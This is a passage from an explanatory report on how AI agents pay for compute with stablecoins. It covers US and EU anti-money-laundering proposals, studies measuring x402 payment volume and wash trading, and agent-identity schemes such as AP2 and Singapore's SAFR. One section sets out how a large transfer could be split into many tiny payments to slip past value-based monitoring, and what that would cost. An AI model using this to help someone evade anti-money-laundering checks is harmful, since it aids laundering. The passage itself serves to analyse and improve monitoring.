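FinCEN proposed two extensions of these duties in 2020, and both failed. One would have made banks and money transmitters verify customers' identities and file reports when customers dealt with self-hosted (self-custodial) wallets. The Treasury withdrew it in August 2024 after wide opposition from the crypto industry, according to Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets*. The other would have cut the $3,000 threshold to $250 for transfers across US borders and applied it to crypto. FinCEN dropped that plan in November 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.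 The lower threshold might have covered a $300 top-up of an agent's wallet from abroad, but not the agent's small purchases.

### Who would count as a customer

Under the June proposal, an account is a "formal relationship" between an issuer and a customer for services such as issuing, redeeming or safekeeping stablecoins. Owning an issuer's stablecoins doesn't by itself create an account, and neither does a transfer that involves the issuer only through its smart contract, such as the USDC contract. A customer is a person who opens an account, and the definition expressly excludes anyone who acquires or redeems stablecoins without dealing directly with the issuer.

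The agencies call direct dealings with the issuer the primary market and all other dealings the secondary market. One of their secondary-market examples is a person paying a vendor from a self-hosted wallet. An agent does much the same when it buys compute through x402.

An issuer's customers would have to supply the same information as a bank's, except that a company would also have to give its date of formation. A developer could say when an agent first ran, but would have no articles of incorporation to confirm it. The agencies also say that a post office box or virtual office doesn't count as a physical address. That could cause trouble for someone who sets up a separate LLC for each agent, if the LLC's only address is rented from a mail-handling company.

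The proposal repeats the bank rule's provision for entities that are not legal persons, such as civic clubs, so an individual who opened an account for an agent would be the customer. A company that opened an account would face a further check under a companion proposal, which FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 10 April. It would extend the beneficial ownership rule to issuers, so an LLC run by software would still need a human in control to deal directly with an issuer such as Circle.

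The definition of an account also covers safekeeping of private keys. If Circle held the keys to an agent's USDC wallet for a customer, it would have to identify that customer. Coinbase would have no duty under this rule if it held the keys to an identical wallet, because it doesn't issue USDC.

The proposed rule's effect is less clear when an agent pays through Circle's x402 facilitator. Circle itself would then submit the payment to the blockchain, which is more than taking part through a smart contract. A seller that signs up for the facilitator probably has a formal relationship with Circle, but an agent that only signs a payment probably doesn't, because it never makes an agreement with Circle. The agencies asked for comments on what the hallmarks of a formal relationship should be.

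### Following one dollar

Suppose a person in the United States buys one USDC at an exchange and sends it to an agent's self-custodial wallet. The agent pays it to a GPU seller, which later turns it into dollars.

| Step | Whom firms must identify now | What the June proposal would change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Circle issues the USDC to the exchange. | Circle verifies the exchange under its own procedures. | Circle must run a full CIP check on the exchange, unless the exchange is exempt, as federally regulated financial institutions are. |
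| 2. The person buys the USDC. | The exchange verifies the person under its own procedures. | Nothing |
| 3. The person sends it to the agent's wallet. | The exchange knows the sender, but needn't establish who controls the wallet. | Nothing |
| 4. The agent pays the GPU seller. | Nobody | Nothing |
| 5a. The seller sells the USDC at an exchange. | The exchange verifies the seller under its own procedures. | Nothing |
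| 5b. Or the seller redeems it with Circle. | Circle verifies the seller under its own procedures. | Circle must probably run a full CIP check on the seller. |

The proposal would therefore change only the two ends of the payment path, and it would change the seller's end only if the seller cashed out directly with Circle. FinCEN and OFAC note in the Federal Register that individual holders generally cash out through an exchange, and a small GPU seller would probably do the same.

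An investigator could still find the person behind this dollar, because the blockchain shows that it came from the exchange and the exchange knows who withdrew it. The person would be harder to trace if the agent had earned the dollar from another self-custodial wallet, or if the dollar had passed through several wallets first. The June proposal wouldn't add a name to the record in either case.

The checklist would apply to the agent only if it tried to redeem USDC with Circle itself. Circle would then need to open an account for it, and the agent would fail for the same reasons as at a bank. But the agent can buy compute from sellers that accept USDC without ever redeeming any. Armstrong's premise that a crypto wallet needs only a key would still hold under the rule.

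The rule is harder to apply to redemption when the holder has no prior relationship with the issuer. Someone can get a stablecoin elsewhere and then ask the issuer to exchange it for dollars. FinCEN and the other agencies think this could make the person a customer, and they asked whether the rule should make an allowance for people who only want to redeem.

A seller might also have to prove its identity twice. An issuer could rely on another firm's check only if a federal financial regulator supervises that firm and the firm certifies its anti-money-laundering program each year. An exchange that is only a money transmitter has no such regulator, so an issuer couldn't rely on its check. Circle could hire an outside company to do the checks but would remain responsible for the result.

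### Why the agencies left out other holders

The agencies argue that a smart contract doesn't give an issuer the information it would need to verify someone's identity. If every transfer created a customer, each issuer would have to identify users all over the world. They say this would be "nearly impossible" and "could potentially cripple the industry".

An issuer could do something like this by programming its contract to move tokens only between addresses it has approved, which is called allow-listing. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, includes it among good practices "where appropriate" in its *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). But neither an agent nor a seller could use a new wallet until the issuer had approved it, and the issuer would have to check millions of people it never deals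 with. The agencies are probably right that few issuers could do this and keep their users.

Their choice is harder to reconcile with FinCEN's own judgment in April that most illicit activity involving stablecoins takes place on the secondary market, which the identity rule wouldn't cover. FATF is worried about the same gap, because a transfer between two self-custodial wallets involves no firm with a duty to check anyone. FATF cites an estimate from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, that stablecoins accounted for 84% of the volume of illicit crypto transactions in 2025. That figure measures the stablecoin share of crypto crime, not the share of stablecoin payments that are criminal.

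FinCEN also doesn't propose to make issuers monitor the secondary market or report suspicious transfers there, because the burden could outweigh the benefit. An issuer might still need to check public blockchain data when it assesses its own customers. For example, it could find that an exchange it serves regularly receives tokens from addresses linked to crime. For wallets that never deal with the issuer, FinCEN relies mainly on the issuer's power to freeze tokens.

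### Freezing and sanctions

An issuer can freeze the tokens in a wallet without having the wallet's keys, because every transfer goes through the issuer's smart contract. If Circle adds an agent's address to the USDC contract's block list, the contract rejects any transfer from that address, even if the agent has validly signed an x402 authorisation.

Some issuers can also "burn" the tokens in a wallet, which removes them from circulation, and issue the same amount to another wallet. US courts regularly order issuers to do this and send the new tokens to a wallet the government controls. The government can therefore take an agent's money without the agent's private key.

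The GENIUS Act requires every licensed issuer to be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, and to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or burn its tokens. The April proposal in the Federal Register would extend both duties to the secondary market. An issuer would have to act when another law or a court order required it to, but wouldn't have to decide for itself whether a payment was illegal.

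The two proposals use "account" differently. An agent's self-custodial wallet isn't an account under the identity rule, so Circle wouldn't have to find out whose it is. But FinCEN counts a wallet address as an account for lawful orders, so a court could order Circle to freeze it.

Sanctions law already applies to the secondary market. US companies generally may not provide services to people on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, or to companies at least half owned by blocked persons. FinCEN and OFAC say that a US issuer breaks this rule if it lets a blocked person trade its stablecoins through its smart contract. The issuer must freeze the tokens and report them to OFAC within ten business days. OFAC can impose a civil penalty even if the issuer had no reason to know whom it was serving.

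Suppose a blocked person funds an agent through three new wallets, and the agent buys GPU time with USDC. Circle, which issues USDC, has provided a prohibited service, although nothing in the payment named that person. An American GPU seller has the same problem, because it bears the risk of not knowing its customer even though it has no duty to run a customer identification program (CIP).

That risk is probably small for a company that sells one-cent calls. OFAC weighs eleven factors when deciding how to respond to a violation, including whether the company had an adequate compliance program. It would be unlikely to pursue a seller that screened wallet addresses but unknowingly accepted a few cents from a sanctioned buyer. The risk would be greater for a seller renting out $50,000 of GPU time to an unknown wallet.

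Freezing works only after someone has linked a wallet to a crime or a sanctioned person. It works well against large balances, and law enforcement has seized hundreds of millions of dollars in stablecoins through orders to issuers. It would do much less against an agent that kept $20 in each wallet and created a new wallet every day.

### The comments, and when the rule would apply

The agencies asked whether any part of the identity rule should extend to the secondary market, and took comments until 21 August 2026. Three days later, PYMNTS reported that regulators wanted the rule to explicitly cover secondary-market firms that have customer relationships, which would include exchanges and some wallet companies. Other open questions were how to treat direct redemption and who is liable when an issuer relies on a bank's identity check.

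Extending the rule to exchanges would probably change little for their customers, whom they already verify, but it could change a good deal for agent wallets. In AWS's arrangement with Coinbase, for instance, Coinbase may know the end user only by an email address. If Coinbase had to treat that user as a CIP customer, it would need everything on the bank's checklist before the agent could spend anything. If a travel company had thousands of such users, many of them might give up at that point.

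Wallet companies would have a reason to argue that they only supply software, because the GENIUS Act's definition of a digital asset service provider includes firms that act as custodians but excludes those that develop self-custodial wallet software. AWS's agent wallets have features of both custodial and self-custodial wallets, so regulators would have to decide how to classify them. Even the wider rule would not cover an agent that generated and kept its own key, because no company would have a customer relationship with it.

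On 17 August, the Treasury separately proposed extending liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*). The proposal covers which stablecoins an exchange may offer and sell, so it wouldn't meet the demand for wider identity checks.

The identity rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. The law firm Troutman (2026) expected a final version in 2027 and cited a FinCEN estimate that the rule would cover about 50 issuers at first. Issuers would have twelve months to comply after the rule is final, so the detailed requirements may not bind anyone until 2028.

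The GENIUS Act takes effect sooner, on 18 January 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has finished its rule on matters such as reserves and redemption but left money laundering and sanctions to separate rules, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Because the Act already requires an "effective" identification program, licensed issuers may need one before the agencies have decided what it must contain.

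### The FATF and the EU

FATF recommends that stablecoin issuers check customers at redemption and be able to freeze tokens on the secondary market, but it doesn't require countries to write special rules for stablecoins beyond those for crypto firms in general. The two US proposals would largely adopt both recommendations and let each issuer decide whether to use allow-listing.

The European Union requires more of exchanges. Under its Transfer of Funds Regulation, which has applied to crypto since 30 December 2024, a crypto firm must record the sender and recipient of a transfer of any size, even if one side uses a self-custodial wallet. For transfers above €1,000 to or from such a wallet, the firm must also assess whether the wallet belongs to its customer. The regulation doesn't cover transfers between two self-custodial wallets with no crypto firm involved.

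If the person in the example used a European exchange, the exchange would need a recipient's name in step 3, even for one dollar. The person could presumably give their own name if they controlled the agent's wallet. It is less obvious what name they should give if the agent alone held the key.

Step 4 would remain anonymous if the GPU seller took payment in a self-custodial wallet. If agents paid into the seller's account at a European exchange, the exchange would need the payer's details for every payment, which is impractical for one-cent calls. The seller could avoid this by collecting the payments in its own wallet and sending the exchange one larger sum each month.

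## What the public payment records show

Blockchain transfers are public even when nobody knows who owns the wallets, so anyone can count x402 payments. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September 2026. This total doesn't show how much agents are buying, because when someone moves a cent between two wallets they own, the record looks the same as a sale. Three studies have tried to separate real purchases from the rest, and their results differ widely.

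### Sorting the payments on Base

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined payments on the Base blockchain from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The blockchain doesn't label a payment as x402, because the seller's 402 reply never reaches it. They therefore counted USDC transfers that used a signed EIP-3009 authorisation and came through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million. Without the facilitator requirement, the count rises by only 3.6 million, but the total value rises to $772 million.

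They then looked for wallets that belonged together, such as a group that had received its first money from the same unusual source. Using these links, they put each payment in one of three classes:

| Class | Test | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of linked wallets | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
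| Internal | Payer and recipient are linked, but some money leaves the group | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | No link found between payer and recipient | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments, paying themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds. Traders call this wash trading when someone does it to make a market look busy, but Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent.

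The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient. That recipient took in $415,765, and 98.34% of it went back to the funder.

The evidence against internal payments is weaker than the evidence against fictitious ones. A company that manages its customers' wallets might also fund them all from one account, and real people might be using its service. Ling and colleagues compare such payments to entries in a payment processor's own ledger, which nobody would count as sales by independent merchants. Excluding them is a sensible way to measure how far x402 has spread, but it could leave out some compute that people really used.

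Their upper limit on independent demand is therefore $20.3 million, which includes both the internal and the unattributed payments. Their lower figure is $187,861, the unattributed money that reached sellers listed in Coinbase's Bazaar catalogue. The upper figure is more than 100 times the lower one, and blockchain data can't be used to narrow the gap. Sellers outside the catalogue may have made real sales, but even the lower figure isn't a guaranteed minimum, because two wallets with no visible link may still have the same owner.

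### Why automation doesn't give a fake away

On other crypto markets, investigators look for signs of a bot, such as identical amounts, regular intervals and many wallets funded from one source. These signs are much less useful here because the genuine customers are also bots. An agent that checks a price every minute for $0.001 makes identical payments at regular intervals. If it uses a wallet company, its money may come from the same account that funds thousands of other agents.

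Ling and colleagues therefore rely mainly on where the money ends up. A facilitator passes a payment to the seller and has no reason to return it to whoever funded the buyer. If the seller's wallet sends the money it receives back to that funder, someone has deliberately sent the money in a circle.

Timing helps a little in telling real payments from fake ones. On a score of how strongly each payer's activity followed a daily rhythm, where 0 means equally active at every hour, the median was 0.79 for payers of advertised services and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious class. This suggests that much of the real demand comes from people giving their agents work while they are awake. But an agent making real payments can also run on a schedule all night, so steady activity at all hours doesn't prove that its payments are fake.

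The researchers also trained models on hand-labelled payers. The models classified 87.82% of the payers in the unattributed class as behaving like manufactured ones. This is the study's least convincing result, as the researchers more or less acknowledge, because the labellers may have shared a stereotype of what a fake payer looks like.

Faking payments is cheap because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the whole count would cost about $355,583 in fees:

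136.7 million payments × $0.0026 ≈ $355,000.

Because fees vary, the estimate ranges from $96,000 to $554,000. A second method, which sampled fees across the whole period, gave $142,996. The wallet operators would pay almost none of this. They need some money to circulate, but they get nearly all of it back. After lnpay's 31.6 million payments, its funder was only $6,917 short.

Operators also have a reason to inflate payment counts. The tracking site x402scan ranks services by number of payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite x402 activity. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell sharply. Several large groups of wallets shut down at about the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

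### Telling an agent from a script

A genuine sale may not involve an agent. A short script can pay for the same weather report every hour, and the blockchain records those payments exactly as it would record an agent's. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to estimate the agents' share for TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company.

Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Three screens removed wallets paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About $25.6 million remained. Two tests for agents then gave a range:

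- **Permissive test.** The payer's average payment was below a dollar, and the amounts varied. This kept 7.5% of the money, or about $1.9 million.
- **Strict test.** The payer also kept this up for months, and had either joined a public registry of agents or paid more than one seller. This kept 0.6%, or about $154,000.

Both tests assume that an agent's payments vary because it tries different services, and that a script's do not. An agent that makes the same one-cent model call all day would fail both. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents with a single purpose. This problem is probably worse for compute than for other purchases, because an agent has good reason to stay with a model that works. A script could also pass the permissive test if it bought something with a changing price. The true share could therefore lie outside the range.

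A GPU seller may not care whether its customer is an agent or a script, since both pay, but the distinction matters for claims such as Armstrong's, which are about agents.

### Visa's average, and why the totals differ

Visa paid for the third study and carried it out with Artemis, a blockchain data company. After removing payments that Artemis identified as wash trading or tests, they counted 109.6 million x402 payments totaling $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026. MPP handled 115,000 payments totaling about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

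Visa writes that the average payment on both protocols is "a fraction of a cent". Its own totals give a different answer:

- x402: $15.0 million / 109.6 million ≈ $0.14
- MPP: $25,000 / 115,000 ≈ $0.22

The claim is still wrong, even though a typical payment can be much smaller than the average. The most common x402 payments in Chainalysis's data are between one and ten cents, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). Visa's argument about card fees still holds, because a fixed fee of 30 cents is about twice an average payment of 14 cents.

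A later set of Artemis figures, in Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026), has a much higher total:

| Measurement | Blockchains | Data up to | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, everything | Base | 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
| Ling and colleagues, without fictitious payments | Base | 23 June 2026 | 107.7 million | $20.3 million | $0.19 |
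| Hodge, before screening | Base, Solana, Polygon | Mid-2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
| Visa and Artemis, filtered | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| Sandmark, from Artemis data, filtered | Several | July 2026 | 144.6 million | $59.8 million | $0.41 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the filters. Artemis's filter flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money around in circles, according to an article on MEXC. These payments seem to match the fictitious class, and removing only that class from the Base data leaves 107.7 million payments, close to Visa's 109.6 million. The match is partly luck, since the dates and blockchains differ, but it suggests that the main dispute is over the 87 million internal payments, which Artemis seems largely to accept as real.

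Artemis's filtered figures are also inconsistent with each other. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports a monthly peak of 4.85 million filtered payments. Even twelve months at that peak would total only 58 million, about half the number in Visa's study. Artemis must have changed its filter or its definition of a payment.

The dates matter most for Polygon, where Sandmark reports $12.0 million of x402 and similar payments in June 2026 and $29.0 million in July, after none from March to May. Hodge's total is very unlikely to include this money, because Ling and colleagues had already found $53.2 million on Base and Solana by late June.

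Polygon's surge may not come from many customers. Its network handled between 224,000 and 248,000 payments almost every day in July, which Sandmark thinks looks more like one large automated process than thousands of separate users. Polygon was also spending $1 million to refund facilitators' transaction fees. Artemis flagged only 2.4% of July's total volume as artificial, but the internal payments on Base suggest that its filter may miss some.

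The protocol's own figures are higher still. In July 2026, the crypto exchange LCX found that x402's homepage listed about 75 million payments worth $24 million in the past 30 days. Sandmark's July figures imply about 17 million payments. The homepage number is closer to the monthly totals from late 2025, so it may have been out of date.

Most of those publishing figures have a commercial interest in agent payments. Coinbase and Polygon want developers to choose their networks. Visa wants to handle both card and stablecoin payments for agents, and its study concludes that both will have a place. Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell tools for tracking blockchain payments, so they benefit if companies think agents need watching. TRM's low estimate of agent activity is more credible because it runs against that interest. Ling and colleagues are university researchers with less money at stake, and they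 promise to release their data and code when their study is formally published.

### What agents buy, and how much of it is compute

Model calls are the largest category in Chainalysis's data, followed by data and search services, according to FintecDaily. US wallets made 88.1% of the payments for model calls. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives examples of agents' purchases, including help from a more capable model and a tool's check of code for security flaws.

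Hodge's monthly breakdown of the sellers TRM could identify on Base shows little sign of a steady market in compute. In late 2025, much of the money went to speculation, probably including the creation of meme tokens, and to one AI analysis service. A single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026. AI services returned in mid-2026, mostly through one router that forwards agents' payments.

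These categories don't give a dollar total for compute. Even if every payment counted in Ling and colleagues' upper limit had bought compute, the total would be $20.3 million over about nine months. AWS alone had sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, though much of that was unrelated to AI. At that rate, AWS sold as much as the upper limit in about an hour and 40 minutes, and as much as the lower figure in less than a minute. Sandmark puts agent payments at 0.19% of activity on seven blockchains in July 2026.

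Sellers' earnings are just as modest. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in the Bazaar catalogue, but they used only 811 separate payment addresses. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. Of the 811, 249 had earned $10 or more. The "upto" scheme, which suits model calls with unpredictable costs, had barely been used by June. All the addresses that offered it had earned at most $1,041, including from fixed-price sales.

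### Purchases that never reach a blockchain

Most of the ways agents buy compute don't appear in these records. When an agent uses its developer's API key, the charge appears on a monthly bill. Card payments are recorded by the card network and the banks, not on a blockchain. Flagship Advisory Partners (2026), a payments consultancy, found no data on agents' payments to ordinary merchants in January and guessed that they were minimal. CryptoSlate says blockchain data also covers only part of MPP, because some of its payments are made by card.

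Stablecoin records can understate use because a session can combine many paid calls into a few blockchain transactions. The number of payments could therefore rise or fall only because software changed how many calls it batches together. The records also can't show whether sellers delivered what agents paid for.

The small totals suggest that agents buy most of their compute some other way, not that they buy little of it. By mid-2026, wallets had not replaced the developer's account, but Armstrong's prediction was about the future and could still come true.

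### Monitoring by value and by count

Firms that watch for money laundering often look for large payments or an unusual number of payments. Hodge points out that agents' payments are below nearly every limit on value but exceed nearly every limit on count. A rule that flagged customers who made more than 100 payments in a day would flag every busy agent within minutes.

A criminal could hide a large transfer among the many small payments by splitting it up. Moving $10,000 in ten-cent payments would take 100,000 payments and cost about $260 at the network fee that Ling and colleagues estimate, which a facilitator might cover. Hodge wants monitoring designed for large numbers of payments instead of large values. Counting payments won't be enough, because so many are harmless or meaningless. It would be more useful to add up what each group of linked wallets sends to each recipient over a month,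 and to check whether the money comes back.

### Does early volume matter?

Supporters of agent payments can fairly reply that new payment methods always start small. Ling and colleagues' data ends when MPP was only three months old, and before AWS made its agent wallets generally available in August 2026. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that "the trend is likely to be exponential", because each new buyer or seller makes the network more useful to others.

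Chainalysis also found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of the active wallets that qualified for the comparison received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. This could mean that developers now rely on agents for regular work, but an operator's own wallets would show the same pattern, since someone funds them for immediate use. Ling and colleagues found that, on Base, wallets in the fictitious class kept paying for longer than customers of advertised services did.

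The 138.5 million total is weaker evidence of growth because a cumulative count can't fall. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reported that growth had slowed in early 2026. The number of separate payers on Base had already dropped from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, according to Ling and colleagues. The average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 832 a month.

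Figures from October 2026 still show a small market with a few heavy users. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) traced $32,900 in payments from 5,620 buyers to known sellers on Base over 30 days, or about $5.85 per buyer. This total is a minimum, and the same page cites an outside figure of $1.24 million for payments through facilitators. In the data behind ASPERN's tracking site, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, 446 addresses made 87% of agent payments, and about half of all payers had paid only once. ASPERN could link 584 of the 39,843 payers, or 1.5%, to a named agent.

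## Credentials that tie an agent to a person

Know your agent (KYA) checks establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, who told a conference in September 2026 that financial firms need to ask "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" A seller might also want to know whether an unfamiliar agent has behaved well before.

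Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A developer could prove their identity while their agent spent money that nobody had authorized it to spend. An agent with a clean record could suddenly change owners.

PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a similar list from Johnny Ayers, chief executive of the identity company Socure, who also wants continuous monitoring. According to the article, the systems for answering such questions don't yet exist at scale. NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026.

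### What each scheme establishes

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help sellers tell approved shopping agents from other bots. The agent signs its web requests with a private key, and the seller checks the signature against the matching public key in a directory. The signature covers the site the agent is visiting and expires within minutes, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere. The seller learns that a registered agent sent the request and whether it is browsing or paying. Amazon could have used such a signature to recognise Meta's Muse agent on its site, though Amazon could still have blocked the agent.

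Skyfire, a startup that runs a payment network for agents, issues signed KYA tokens that identify the agent, the platform it runs on and the person or company behind it. A seller that trusts Skyfire can use the token instead of a sign-up form, but the token is only as reliable as Skyfire's checks.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, gives an agent an entry in a public registry. The entry is a transferable blockchain token that points to a description of the agent. Companion registries hold customers' feedback and other parties' checks of the agent's work. The entry belongs to a blockchain address, which needn't identify anyone. The feedback is easy to fake, as x402 payments are, because an operator with 100 wallets could leave 100 good reviews.

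Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy. Eco points out that AP2 doesn't move money itself, so a card, bank transfer or stablecoin can settle the purchase.

| Scheme | Which software? | Who is the principal? | What may it do? | Has it behaved well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Only which key it holds | Sometimes, through the user's credential | Yes, in detail | No |
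| Trusted Agent Protocol | Which registered agent | The agent can pass on customer details | Only whether it is browsing or paying | No |
| Skyfire KYA | Agent and platform | Yes | Only with a separate payment token | No |
| ERC-8004 | A registry entry | An address, perhaps anonymous | No | Customer feedback, which may be fake |

A seller could combine these schemes. It might use Visa's protocol to recognise the agent and an AP2 mandate to check the purchase.

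### One AP2 mandate, from approval to evidence

Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes the first version of AP2, which had an Intent Mandate for the user's request and a Cart Mandate for the final purchase. The version released in April 2026 has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. A mandate is "open" while it only sets limits and "closed" once it applies to a particular purchase. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, now oversees work on the standard.

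AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a $199 pair of trainers with a $200 limit. A fixed block of GPU time from a seller's catalogue would work the same way:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of a particular shoe from one shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200, to that shop, for that checkout only.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that runs ordinary code and no AI model, shows the user these limits. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. Each contains the agent's public key, so a thief would also need the agent's private key to use them. In the sample, they expire after an hour.
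3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the item and price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this $199 purchase.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks the payment against the limits and releases a payment token.
6. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandates. The shop checks the item against the limits, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
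7. The bank that issued the card approves or declines the charge, and the agent gets signed receipts from the shop and the processor.

The shop sees the shoe and the user's rules about what to buy. If the card network passes the payment mandate on to the bank, the bank can see the $199 price, the $200 limit, the shop and the card, but not the shoe.

Both closed mandates contain the same hash, which links them. The hash is a short fingerprint of the shop's signed record of the purchase, normally computed with SHA-256. Changing the item or price in that record would change the hash, so nobody could attach the approval to a different cart without creating a detectable mismatch.

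In a dispute, an investigator would recompute *H(d)* from the shop's record, compare it with both mandates, and check that the receipts refer to the same mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long the parties must keep this evidence, how others can retrieve it, or how a card network should use it. The evidence shows what the user approved and what the agent ordered, but not whether the shoes arrived or why the agent chose them.

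Who signed in step 2 also matters. AP2 allows the user to sign the mandate with their own credential, such as a digital version of a bank card, or the agent's provider to sign with its own key after getting the user's approval. The sample open mandates carry a provider's key. When the provider signs, the evidence depends on its word that the user agreed, and the provider may be a party to the dispute.

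For repeated purchases, a principal can set a total budget, such as $50 for model calls from one seller. The agent could then buy calls whenever it needed them, and the payment firm would have to keep a running total and check that each new charge kept the total within the budget. That is reasonable for a few $10 top-ups, but exchanging mandates and receipts for every one-cent call would add a lot of work to a very small sale.

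### Singapore's proposal

*Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (PYMNTS, August 2026) reported that Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), wanted banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money. The source is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that MAS published on 3 July and developed with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

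A bank that ignored SAFR would not break a rule, although PYMNTS writes that MAS "is asking banks" to make these checks. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate what future guidance will require. MAS called it "an industry-developed framework" in the announcement that Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper* (2026) quotes.

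Pressure on banks is more likely to come from MAS's general guidelines on AI risk. MAS told Singapore's parliament on 5 August that these will cover agents too. The guidelines, which MAS was still finalising, will set out principles instead of fixed technical rules.

SAFR covers agents that act, as opposed to those that only advise a person. Fintech News Singapore lists agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders, approve credit, file regulatory reports or settle insurance claims. Before any such action goes through, the agent's software or a gateway produces a record, called a governance envelope, of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four parts of the system that then handle it:

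- an identity check, which compares the agent with its entry in a registry;
- a repository of rules, drawn from regulation, the institution's policies and the user's own mandates;
- an engine that applies the rules and decides what happens;
- an audit log that records each decision and reveals later tampering.

Suppose a bank runs an agent that pays a business customer's suppliers. The customer has approved one GPU seller and payments of up to $1,000 without a human. The engine's four possible decisions might then look like this:

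| Proposed payment | Decision |
|---|---|
| $40 to the approved seller | Execute automatically |
| $40 to the approved seller, for the tenth time in an hour | Execute, but flag for review |
| $5,000 to the approved seller | Wait for a human to approve |
| $40 to a seller the customer has banned | Deny |

The proposal's main strength is that the check happens before payment, so it can stop a transfer on any payment rail, provided the agent has no other way to pay. An investigator can use an audit trail to work out what went wrong, but by then money sent on a blockchain may be impossible to recover.

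Frequent human approval would take a lot of time. If a company's agents made 60,000 payments a month and the engine sent 1% of them to a person, that person would have 600 to review. At one minute each, that would take ten hours, and the reviewer might start approving them without reading. The rules would have to let nearly all small payments through and reserve human review for large or unusual ones.

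SAFR is meant to enable financial institutions to deploy agents with trust, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. It isn't designed to identify every outside agent that uses a bank customer's card, and a developer's agent that pays for compute from a self-custodial wallet might never go through a SAFR check. The registry also ties an agent more directly to an institution's records than to a named human, so the institution still has to decide who supervises the agent. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, points to a separate national framework for AI agents, which says organisations should assign oversight roles and ensure "meaningful human accountability".

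The white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC and its subsidiary Bank of Singapore. Further pilots are to follow through a new Future of Finance Institute. On 6 September, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they were working, through the MAS industry group that developed SAFR, on a way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise one another's trusted agents. These companies would benefit from a standard built around their own services, but they also run many of the systems that would have to adopt it.

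### An agent that makes a thousand copies of itself

For a large research task, an agent might start 1,000 copies of itself, each of which buys one five-cent model call and shuts down a minute later. The calls cost only $50 in total, but it is unclear how many agents a seller or bank should count.

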